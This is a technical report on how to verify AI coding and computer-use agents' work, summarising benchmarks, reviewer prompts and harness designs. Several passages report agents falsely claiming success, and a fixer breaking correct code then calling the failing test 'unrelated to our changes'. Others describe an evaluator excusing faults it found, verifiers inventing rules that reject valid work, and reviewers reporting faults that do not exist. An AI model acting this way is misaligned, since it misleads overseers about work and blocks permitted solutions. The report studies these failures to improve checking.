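| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

VeriCUA left 18% to 30% of runs undecided, and the table counts these as not accepted. Across the three benchmarks, it did not accept about 80% of the runs in which the agent falsely reported completion. In one Android run, VeriCUA found that the agent's report was false by reading the phone's media database. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided more cases when it could read files and databases directly as well as inspect the screen, and false acceptances did not increase.

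The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts. Dong and colleagues reviewed runs that OSWorld's checkers had marked as failed and found that 14% of them had been wrongly rejected, so some of VeriCUA's apparent false acceptances on that benchmark may have been correct.

Rosset and colleagues used human labels instead. Their Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each. A long run may show an error in a single screenshot halfway through, and a verifier that looks only at the last few would miss it. They compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 106 web tasks labelled by outside annotators.

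| Verifier | Model | Kappa with people | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, which was a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57. Much of the reduction in false acceptances came from the newer model, but the Universal Verifier still did better with the same model. Its false-acceptance rate was only 1% on 140 runs the researchers used during development, so 8% is the better guide to new work. It also rejected almost a third of the successful runs.

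When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had found failures that the annotators missed. Some annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation.

Other projects report higher agreement. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 97.0% of runs after weighting for how often it accepted runs. People reviewed 480 runs that the judge accepted and found 475 complete successes and five partial ones. In a separate sample of 480 runs that it rejected, 25 were complete successes. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a model that checked the final screen agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. The tasks, agents and definitions of success differ, so these figures don't show which verifier is best.

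Once a verifier can find the evidence, most remaining disagreements may be about what a criterion means. Sauron's developers reviewed all 65 cases, out of 2,586 criteria, where it disagreed with human labels. In 48, Sauron interpreted the criterion more strictly than the annotators did, often failing the work because of one clause or the criterion's literal wording. Only three were about what the evidence showed. All the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing personal-assistant tasks.

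### Judging how a page looks

Visual quality is one of the harder things for these verifiers to judge. In Dücker and colleagues' banking tasks, Gandalf was wrong on 16.1% of the criteria about fonts, colours, alignment and layout, compared with 4.8% of those about whether a stated figure was correct. The other three verifiers were wrong on 16.2% to 25.0% of the visual criteria.

People disagree about appearance too. In *WebRISE* (2026), two human groups gave the same visual judgment on 85% of generated web pages (kappa 0.77). A model agreed with the human majority on 81% (kappa 0.69).

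Specific criteria help models judge work more accurately. *WebVR* (2026) had models judge recreated web pages from their code, a video of the page or both. Without written criteria, the models agreed with interface designers 59.3% to 66.7% of the time, depending on which of these they were given. With criteria, agreement rose to between 76.7% and 86.7%, and was highest when the models had both the code and the video.

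Adding screen recordings doesn't always help a model judge an agent's work. In *BrowserArena* (2025), people and models chose the better of two web agents on 25 tasks. GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 79% of the time when it read only the text record, 68% when it also saw screen recordings, and 48% when it saw only the recordings. Its stated confidence nevertheless rose when it had only the recordings. The sample is small, and GPT-4o is an old model.

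A page can also look right and not work. *UI2App* (2026) tested six models on building working web applications from screenshots. The model whose pages looked most like the originals scored 4.5 times lower on working interactions than the best model on that measure.

For the CSV task, the verifier should therefore use screenshots only for the visual questions. It could take screenshots before and after the change at each width, then ask the model whether the new button matches the height and style of its neighbours and whether it pushes anything out of place. These questions give the model much more to check than "Does the page look good?"

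## Finding the gap or finishing the task

Specific questions help a model judge a page, and the verifier's overall instruction matters too. A user could give a fresh session the same request and artifact with either the instruction "Find where the result falls short of the request" or "Make sure this task is complete." The model can satisfy the first by listing faults, but the second requires the work to be finished.

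| | "Find where the result falls short" | "Make sure this task is complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A list of differences between the artifact and the request | A finished artifact |
| Permitted tools | Reading the work, and running it in a disposable copy | The same, plus editing the artifact |
| Stopping rule | Every acceptance criterion has a status | The session judges that nothing is left to do |
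| Output | Findings with evidence | A changed artifact and a new work report |
| Likely error | False rejection, from reporting faults that don't exist | False acceptance, from excusing a fault or adding one during a repair |

An instruction to find gaps doesn't stop a session with edit access from fixing them, so the harness has to restrict the session's permissions. An instruction to finish the task also lets the session decide when the task is finished.

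### Both instructions on the CSV export

In the invented CSV example, suppose the generator edited `billing/invoice.js` to add a date-formatting function that the new export code uses.

With the first instruction, the verifier reruns the existing tests in a clean checkout, and they pass. It returns three findings with evidence: the off-screen button, the cancelled orders in the file and the edit in the billing folder. It might also add a fourth finding, that the export has no progress bar for large files. A generator that acted on this finding would add code the user never asked for.

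With the second instruction, the session finds the off-screen button and makes the toolbar wrap on narrow screens. It changes the export to write only the rows on the page, which removes the cancelled orders. But the session has decided for the user that the export should leave out matching orders on other pages. It leaves the billing edit in place because the export needs the date function. It runs the tests and reports, "The export is complete and all tests pass."

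The second run fixed the button without anyone having to pass a message, and for a small shop it fixed the filter too. But the user doesn't learn that the generator edited the billing folder, and nobody has checked the new export code.

### A repair needs its own check

A verifier that repairs the work becomes a second generator, and the final artifact then contains code that no separate verifier has checked. If the same session then judges the result, it is judging edits it made in its own earlier turns. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in this situation.

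Reviewing agents sometimes make faulty repairs. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search in which teams of agents looked for security flaws and other defects. In libfuse, a file-system library, reviewers from one model family approved 19 proposed fixes, and a model from another family then found errors in three of them.

A repair can also change code that was not at fault. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote a patch, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the review. In one task, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colour values. The reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet called the failure "unrelated to our changes".

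That pipeline kept the reviewer and the fixer apart, so separation alone doesn't stop a repair from spreading. The case better supports checking every repair, whoever makes it. When Imbue ran the pipeline on 15 patches that already passed all tests, only one got worse. Review also fixed real faults. One patch for the server-configuration tool Ansible went from passing 22 of 23 tests to passing all 23 with every fixer Imbue tried.

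A silent repair also removes the record of the fault. In the CSV example, the operators could not count the unfiltered export as a false success or change the generator's instructions to prevent another. If the repair is wrong, there is no written finding to test it against.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, looked at what a second model does when it has to "review and improve" a draft. They compared its accuracy with the real draft, with an empty draft in the right format, and with no draft at all. With A for accuracy, the gain over the first model splits into three parts:

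gain = (A with draft − A with empty draft) + (A with empty draft − A alone) + (A alone − A of first model)

The terms measure the effect of the draft's content, the effect of having something to revise, and the gain from having the second model do the task itself. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 33.3% of the time. Gemini Flash was right 89.9% of the time alone, 90.4% with an empty draft and 87.4% when it revised GPT-4o-mini's answers. The draft's content therefore changed the score by −3.0 points, having something to revise by +0.5, and having Gemini Flash do the task itself by +56.6. Gemini Flash was answering the questions itself, and the draft made no significant difference.

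On programming-contest problems, a second model did significantly worse when it reviewed a weak draft than when it started from an empty stub. Ning and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in the first model's design. Strong drafts did help weaker reviewers. The problems were small and self-contained, the models were older, and a repository contains more that is worth keeping. Still, the experiment suggests that asking a model to improve the work produces another attempt at the task, which then needs its own verifier.

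### Read-only verification

The alternative is a verifier that can read the generator's branch and run it in a fresh checkout, but can't change it. Vercel's tutorial builds one. The verifier receives the approved specification, the acceptance criteria, the branch and the generator's evidence, but not its private reasoning. It fills in a form with a pass or fail for each criterion, the evidence for each result, the commands it ran and a verdict. A verdict of "request changes" means there are specific problems that the generator can fix, and "reject" means the approach can't work. The findings go back to the generator, which repairs the same branch. After two such cycles, the work goes to a person.

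The tutorial includes a good test of the arrangement, in which the reader weakens one of the generator's tests so that it no longer covers uppercase input. The generator's test command still succeeds, but the verifier should request changes.

The read-only restriction has to cover only the branch, not the whole machine, because builds and browser tests create files. Vercel backs up the instruction "Never modify files" with a read-only shell, and Anthropic's documentation shows how to create a review agent with the same restriction. Restricting permissions is safer than relying on the instruction, which the verifier may not follow.

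A verifier's findings don't need to contain a repair plan. Imbue gave the models fixing the code either a full review, with long explanations, or a summary of the same review. Across 64 trials, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after a full review and 19 after a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9, respectively. In the worst case, Sonnet restructured eight files after the full review, and the patch went from passing 16 of 17 tests to passing 8. With the summary, Sonnet fixed the same issues in four lines. Letting the fixer skip issues it was unsure about also removed Sonnet's worst failures. A strong generator may not need this protection.

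After a repair, the verifier should confirm that the open findings are gone and rerun the deterministic checks on the whole artifact. The repair loop also needs a limit. Anthropic's coding agent can run a script that stops a turn from ending until a check passes, but it ends the turn anyway after the script blocks it eight times in a row. The harness then has to record the task as unfinished.

There is a reasonable case for letting the verifier fix the faults it finds. It has already reproduced the fault and found the relevant code, while the generator would have to load all of this again. For a missing import or a misspelled label, writing a message to the generator may take longer than making the repair.

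Letting the verifier make repairs saves only the handover. A read-only verifier checks the code, hands it over for repair and checks it again, and the second check is still necessary when the verifier makes the repair itself. Skipping that check would save more time but would mean accepting unchecked code. If speed matters, the verifier could record the finding, make the repair in a separate commit and leave the verdict to another fresh session. This seems sensible where a deterministic check covers the repair, but a poor choice where the repair depends on how someone interprets the request.

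### Anthropic's three-agent harness

In March 2026, Anthropic published a developer's account of a harness with separate agents for planning, building and judging. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* names the developer as Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs.

Rajasekaran began with web page designs. The generator produced a page, and an evaluator opened it in a browser, scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. This went on for 5 to 15 rounds. Scored examples brought the evaluator's judgments closer to Rajasekaran's own. The wording of the criteria also affected the pages. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed them towards one look. Scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last.

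The version for whole applications had three agents:

- The planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. It left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would have spread into the code.
- The generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviewed its own work before handing it over.
- The evaluator clicked through the running application with Playwright, and also tested the server and the database. It scored each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A score below the minimum on any of these failed the sprint, and the generator received detailed feedback.

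Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on a "sprint contract" that defined what finished work would look like. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed, and the generator wrote code only after that. The contract for a level editor had 27 criteria.

Agreeing on the criteria first keeps the evaluator from fitting them to the finished work, the problem Rosset and colleagues had with their early lists. But the generator drafts the contract from the planner's specification. In the main test, the user asked for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviours and a playable test mode. The planner, told to be ambitious, expanded this into 16 features over ten sprints, including music and an AI level designer. Checking the work against the contract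 can't show whether the user wanted the additions.

A single agent running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, also attempted the game maker. Its application looked fine at first, but the characters in the game didn't respond to any input. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

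The evaluator did not work well at first. It found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. It also tested only the obvious paths. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to correct them. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and faults in deeply nested features. Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

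This evaluator excused faults even though it had made no repairs itself. A fixed rule for the verdict helps, because a criterion marked "unmet" then fails the work whatever explanation follows. The rule doesn't help if the model's reasoning leads it to mark the criterion as met despite the fault.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The generator could now often do tasks on its own that had needed an evaluator, and for those tasks the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead". It was still useful on harder work. The new harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in a second round, that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing.

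Rajasekaran built the harness, judged the results and didn't repeat the trials. The single agent had no planner, no contracts and less than a twentieth of the budget, so the game-maker comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator alone contributed. For the price of the full harness run, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best game. The account is still useful as a description of how an evaluator fails, because the evaluator's own logs recorded the faults it excused.

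### Prompts that make a reviewer agree

The instruction "Make sure this task is complete" suggests that the work is nearly finished. None of the experiments here tested that wording, but several tested reviewers that were given a favourable claim about the work.

*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on finding code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design, such as an overlong function. Some prompts contained a false hint. The most damaging hint was that the code had already passed static analysis, an automatic check that reads code without running it. Both models tended to accept this, and they found no cases of some smells. The statement "all tests pass" in a work report is a very similar claim.

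Reviewers can also pick up such claims from the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a separate study from the one on work reports, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects. Each task is a past change containing a bug that people later confirmed. In one task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the change description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did something else. Every model endorsed the code. Reviewers spent only about 8% of their turns running code, so they had few chances to notice such a mismatch.

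Reviewers' odds of finding a bug were also about half as high when the change was itself a bug fix, after adjusting for size and similar factors. The researchers suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks. If so, a verifier told to confirm completion could have the same problem, since it would focus on the feature the user asked for.

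### Prompts that make a reviewer object

Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that acting on all of them leads to needless abstraction, defensive code and tests for cases that can't happen.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured something close to this. They gave five models a written requirement and a short Python function, without tests, and asked whether the function met the requirement. Each task came in a correct and a faulty version. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked the model to explain a "no" and fix the code. These are results on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks:

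| Model | False rejection, yes or no only | False rejection, with explanation and fix | False acceptance, yes or no only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, its false-rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%, or from 184 correct functions to 451. These 267 additional false rejections came with at most 19 fewer false acceptances, a ratio of at least 14 to 1. Half the functions in this test were faulty, and the ratio gets worse when most of the work is correct.

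The effect is less certain for the other two models. When Jin and Chen used the longer prompt again in a later experiment, Claude's false-rejection rate on HumanEval was 46.0%, ten points higher than in the table. Gemini's was 25.0%, nine points lower, which eliminates its increase. GPT-4o's rate was 70.7%, so its increase is much larger than this variation. The models are also old, and some of the requirements are vague enough that a rejection may have been a fair reading.

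In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would reveal it. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would have prevented few of these rejections.

Asking for more findings helps less with newer models. Yang and colleagues used their review benchmark to compare a default prompt with one that asked for a more comprehensive list. The reviewer ranked its findings by severity. The figures below are averages over the whole set.

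| Model | Findings per review, default → comprehensive | Known bug among the top five findings, default → comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 → 4.6 | 57% → 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 → 4.7 | 58% → 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 → 10.0 | 72% → 71% |

The longer lists help the first two models. Opus 5 wrote 60% more findings, but its top five were no more likely to include the known bug. The benchmark checks only for that one bug, so the extra findings aren't necessarily wrong, but someone still has to read them.

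The number of findings a reviewer reports is a poor measure of how bad the work is. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), agents reviewed 265 changes that introduced a security flaw, then reviewed repaired versions of the same changes. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws and GLM 5.3 found 74.7%. Neither wrongly reported the flaw in a repaired version, but their total findings fell by only 4% and 6%, respectively. Some of the remaining findings may have been real, because ordinary code has other faults, but a rule that accepts work only when the reviewer reports nothing would rarely accept anything.

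Repeating the review makes this worse. In Song's experiment with planted errors, one reviewer found three real errors in a piece of code. After a round of questions and answers, it reported seven more findings, but only one was a real error. The rest included concerns about speed, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. In half of the 30 artifacts, the second round found no new planted errors.

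### Making "no fault" an acceptable answer

The most useful remedy is to require evidence for each finding. PhotoStructure's *Most AI code reviews are noise. Here's how to fix that* describes a review prompt with the rule "No proof, no report", which requires the reviewer to show a real scenario in which the code fails. For the unfiltered export, the proof would be the filter setting, the expected order numbers and the exported file.

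Agreement between reviewers is no substitute for testing. In Agarwal's project, ten review agents unanimously confirmed a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A fresh session then compiled and tested the library and found that the flaw didn't exist. Agarwal's process already included attempts to refute findings, which eliminated about 79% of some 171 candidates. After the OpenSSL case, Agarwal also required every finding to be confirmed in practice. These counts are retrospective and come from one person's project, but they fit the pattern in Jin and Chen's data, where most invented faults were claims that nobody had checked by running the code.

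Jin and Chen tried to automate the test. When a model rejected a function and proposed a fix, a program ran both versions and overturned the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose slightly for most models. However, the program used the benchmark's own tests, which correct functions pass by design. A verifier of new work has no such tests, so the benefit there should be smaller.

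The evidence should describe the failure, not just the supposed cause. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval function, its explanation matched the symptom 98.2% of the time but the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the matches, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a generator that receives steps to reproduce the failure can look for the cause itself.

A reviewer also needs to be allowed to report no faults. Under PhotoStructure's prompt, the reviewer must write "No issues found" when that is the result, and must not pad the list. If a prompt required a minimum number of faults, the reviewer would have to invent some when the work was sound. An upper limit is safer. A sample prompt from Anthropic allows at most five minor findings per review and reserves the label "Important" for those that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy. Anthropic's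 code review service also leaves out missing test coverage by default. That default would have removed most of the complaints in Imbue's experiment, where the reviewer raised issues with 8 of the 15 patches that already passed, and in six cases asked for more tests.

Strict rules about proof can lead a verifier to dismiss real faults, especially those that appear only under rare timing or on a machine the verifier doesn't have. In Agarwal's project, the agents unanimously dismissed a suspected flaw in a colour-management library, but it was later revived and became a publicly registered vulnerability. The verifier can record an unproven suspicion as "not established" rather than dismiss it.

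*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that review agents should be able to answer "I don't know", because an unsure model may otherwise just approve. Vercel's form doesn't offer that option for individual criteria, so a verifier that can't run a Windows-only check has to record a pass or a fail. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* (2026) recommends giving each unresolved finding an owner and naming the evidence that would settle it. The reviewer should also withdraw findings that the evidence disproves. Otherwise, a reviewer could block work indefinitely by marking findings "not established".

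An instruction that combines these remedies might read:

> Compare the result with the request. Mark each acceptance criterion as met, unmet or not established. Use "unmet" only if you can quote the part of the request that the work breaks and give steps that reproduce the failure. If you can't settle a criterion, name the check that would. Do not edit the work. If every criterion is met, write "No gaps found" and stop.

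For the CSV export, a verifier that follows this would report the button, the cancelled orders and the billing edit. It would have to leave out the progress bar, because it couldn't quote any part of the request that asks for one.

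## How accurate verifiers are and when they are worth their cost

Careful instructions don't guarantee correct verdicts, so a verifier needs measuring. Two rates describe it. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of valid work that it accepts, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid work that it rejects. If the verifier always gives a verdict, its false-rejection rate is 1 − TPR and its false-acceptance rate is 1 − TNR. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates:

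balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2

Plain accuracy can mislead because it depends on the share of results that are valid. If 90 of 100 results are valid, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as a verifier that rejects everything.

### VerifierBench

Many of the verifiers described so far are models that judge the work directly. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents instead wrote programs to act as verifiers. For each of 222 tasks, the agent received the same request and environment as an agent doing the task, and had up to 90 minutes to write a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution.

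The researchers then ran each program on hidden cases, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid cases were a reference solution for each task, 840 versions with cosmetic changes and 504 that solved the task in another way. The 3,427 invalid cases included unfinished work, near misses and 798 attacks, such as faked signs of success.

Across 19 models in the same harness, the TPR ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and the TNR from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model was better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. These are some of the results:

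| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid work accepted (TPR) | Invalid work rejected (TNR) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 77.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 55.3% |

The share of valid work that verifiers accepted varied widely by type of task. On average, the models' verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid work when checking a list of tool calls, 40.2% when checking code changes, and 27.7% when checking actions in a simulated system such as a shop or a bank. They rejected an average of between 85% and 91% of invalid work for all three types.

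In the records of nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task, valid or not. These verifiers also inflate the true negative rate (TNR), since they never accept bad work.

A separate batch of verifiers by GPT-6 Astra varied widely in quality. In one of its four settings, 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, which accounted for 551 of the 587 false rejections. The other 147 wrongly rejected only 36 of 1,015 valid cases (3.5%), and the published rates imply that they rejected about 92% of invalid work. At least for this model, verifiers tended to be either quite good or useless, and testing one on a single correct solution would usually have shown which it was.

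Giving GPT-6 Astra more reasoning effort changed its balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Each task allowed 20 program runs for exploration and testing combined. In the common harness, the model used all 20 on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort.

Changing the harness had larger effects, though other settings changed with it. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 83.1% in Claude Code, the best result, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 76.4% to 63.1% in Codex. The researchers generated each set of verifiers only once, so small differences between models may be noise.

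### A permitted query that a verifier forbade

In one banking task, an agent must submit a credit-card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The agent may also look up the customer's dispute history, which changes nothing.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for this task that used a list of allowed tools to try to catch unrelated changes to the bank's data. The list omitted the dispute-history query, even though the query was in the public list of tools. All nine valid solutions used the query, and the verifier rejected them without running any, saying each contained an "unrelated or unsupported mutation".

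The agent had tried to test its verifier on a solution it believed was correct, but it had used up its program runs and could no longer replay the solution. In its final message, the agent acknowledged that it had never completed a test on valid work. Even with more runs, this test would have missed the fault, because the solution didn't include the query.

A verifier can also pass its author's tests and still reject all valid work. For a bug in Django, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any patch to a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to protect the tests from tampering. The model's own test patch passed because it edited a different file. The verifier rejected all four valid patches because they edited an ordinary source file with that name. In three other settings, the same model wrote verifiers that accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the ban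 was not needed to catch the invalid patches.

Yin, Chen and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers in this way. In eight, the agent had tested only solutions that the unjustified rule allowed. In the other eight, no valid solution had passed. They picked these verifiers to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

### Auditing the reference verifiers

The benchmark needs correct labels, and its source tasks came with verifiers that could themselves be wrong. The researchers put these reference verifiers and the hidden cases through six checks:

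- Replay: the reference verifier's verdict on every case has to match the label the researchers gave it.
- Repeatability: a second run from the same starting state has to give the same verdict.
- Provenance: each recorded verdict has to link to the exact case and verifier version that produced it.
- Consistency: two cases that look identical to the verifier can't have opposite labels.
- Trivial verifiers: the cases have to expose a program that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
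- Mutation: after the researchers alter one of the verifier's rules, at least one case has to get a different verdict.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the check loaded a page in a browser and passed it if no script triggered an alert, so the page also passed if the browser crashed.

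Three tasks from SWE-bench Verified also had faulty verifiers. They gave full credit if the test report was empty, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

The 222 remaining tasks passed all six checks, and their cases detected all 1,410 changes to the rules. This is good evidence that the cases test the rules in the reference verifiers, but it can't show that those rules match the request, because a label and a verifier can agree and both be wrong.

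### What a verdict is worth

A user sees a verdict and wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how much of the incoming work is valid as well as on the two rates. With p as the valid share:

valid share of accepted work = p·TPR ÷ [p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)]

valid share of rejected work = p(1 − TPR) ÷ [p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)·TNR]

Suppose 70 of 100 results are valid and the verifier has GPT-6 Astra's rates, 67.4% and 94.6%:

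| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 47.2 | 22.8 | 70 |
| Invalid results | 1.6 | 28.4 | 30 |
| All results | 48.8 | 51.2 | 100 |
| Share that is valid | 97% | 45% | 70% |

The user can rely on the 49 acceptances, since 97% of them are correct. The 51 rejections are right only slightly more often than they are wrong, because 45% of the rejected results are valid. A harness that discarded every rejected result would lose almost a third of the valid ones.

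A better generator makes rejections even less reliable. If 95 of the 100 results were valid, about 87% of the rejected results would be valid. If only 20 were valid, just 8% of the rejected results would be valid, but so would only 76% of the accepted ones.

This is an illustration, because the benchmark's rates are averages over tasks. On any one task, the verifier would probably accept nearly all the valid results or none of them.

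### Testing a verifier before relying on it

The failures in VerifierBench suggest how to test a verifier, although the researchers did not measure how much such tests help. The user needs a small set of cases with known answers. For the CSV export, it could look like this:

| Kind of case | Example | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good work | A correct export that a developer has checked by hand | Accept |
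| Valid alternative | The server builds the file instead of the browser, or the change puts its code in a new file | Accept |
| Planted fault | The export ignores the filter | Reject |
| Planted fault | The button is off-screen at 375 pixels | Reject |
| Planted fault | One line in the billing folder is different | Reject |
| Attack | The code is unchanged, but the work report claims success | Reject |

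The known-good case comes first because it exposes a verifier that rejects everything. If that case can't run, for example because the database is unavailable, the test is incomplete and the verifier isn't ready to use.

Valid alternative solutions expose rules that the verifier enforces but the request doesn't contain. To find useful alternatives, the user can check whether each of the verifier's reasons for rejecting work comes from the request or a documented rule of the system. If a reason comes from neither, the user should add a test case that violates the verifier's rule but still fulfills the request. In the banking example, that would have been a solution with the extra query.

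Each planted fault should break only one criterion. If a case breaks several, the verifier may reject it for one of them, and the user won't notice that it doesn't check another. Planted faults are easier to anticipate than a generator's own mistakes, so it is worth adding every false acceptance discovered later to the test set.

The last test is to alter one of the verifier's checks on purpose and rerun all the cases. If the user switches off the comparison of the billing folder, for example, the verifier should accept the case with the billing edit. If no verdict changes, either the cases don't test that check or another check catches the same fault. The user restores the altered check afterwards.

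A verifier that includes a model should judge each case several times, since its verdict can vary. Small tests also support only modest claims about accuracy. If a verifier accepts all 20 valid results in a test, its actual false-rejection rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

### Reviewers with the opposite weakness

Some verifiers are too lenient. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written Django patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct by the corrected labels. The reviewers, which could read and run the code, accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

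| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Part of the contrast with VerifierBench comes from how the patches were selected. All the wrong patches had already passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so the obvious failures had been filtered out. Reviewers were also prompted to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

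Some of the false acceptances may not be mistakes. A model that compared the failing tests with the original issues classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing on behaviour the issue didn't require. Of the six that clearly broke a requirement, Opus at medium effort accepted only one. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that the tests caught. No person checked these classifications, and the paper's authors include developers of a code-review product.

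The same reviewer makes less difference when most patches are already correct. If 83.3% of incoming patches are correct, 90.9% of the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort are correct.

### Catch rates and costs of code review

On Yang and colleagues' open-source review tasks, which include the Selenium example, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of the known bugs among its top five findings. Each review cost an average of $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes. That is about 31 times the price of the Django reviews by Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 ran at a very high effort setting and reviewed changes to many different projects.

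Opus 4.6 had caught 47.7% of these bugs, so catch rates have risen quickly. In an earlier benchmark, *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight older models caught more than 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because human reviewers also raise issues other than bugs.

Results on public code may overstate how well the agents perform. On 800 tasks from one company's private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the private tasks, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks. This difference explained about a fifth of the performance gap.

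Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, multi-agent setups raised the catch rate by an average of only 2.8 points, at 3.68 times the cost.

Human and automated review found different bugs. Human reviewers had caught 50% of the bugs before the changes were merged, and together with the best agent they would have caught 82.1%. The human score was set by the benchmark's design, which took half the bugs from review comments and half from later fixes, so the overlap between human and agent findings is more informative.

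It is less clear whether these findings lead to better code. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) had a model from another provider review patches for 12 GitHub issues, then let the model that wrote each patch decide what to change. In the 40 of 48 planned workflows that finished, the review never changed whether the patch passed the hidden tests. Twelve issues are too few to rule out a benefit, and a pass-or-fail test misses smaller improvements.

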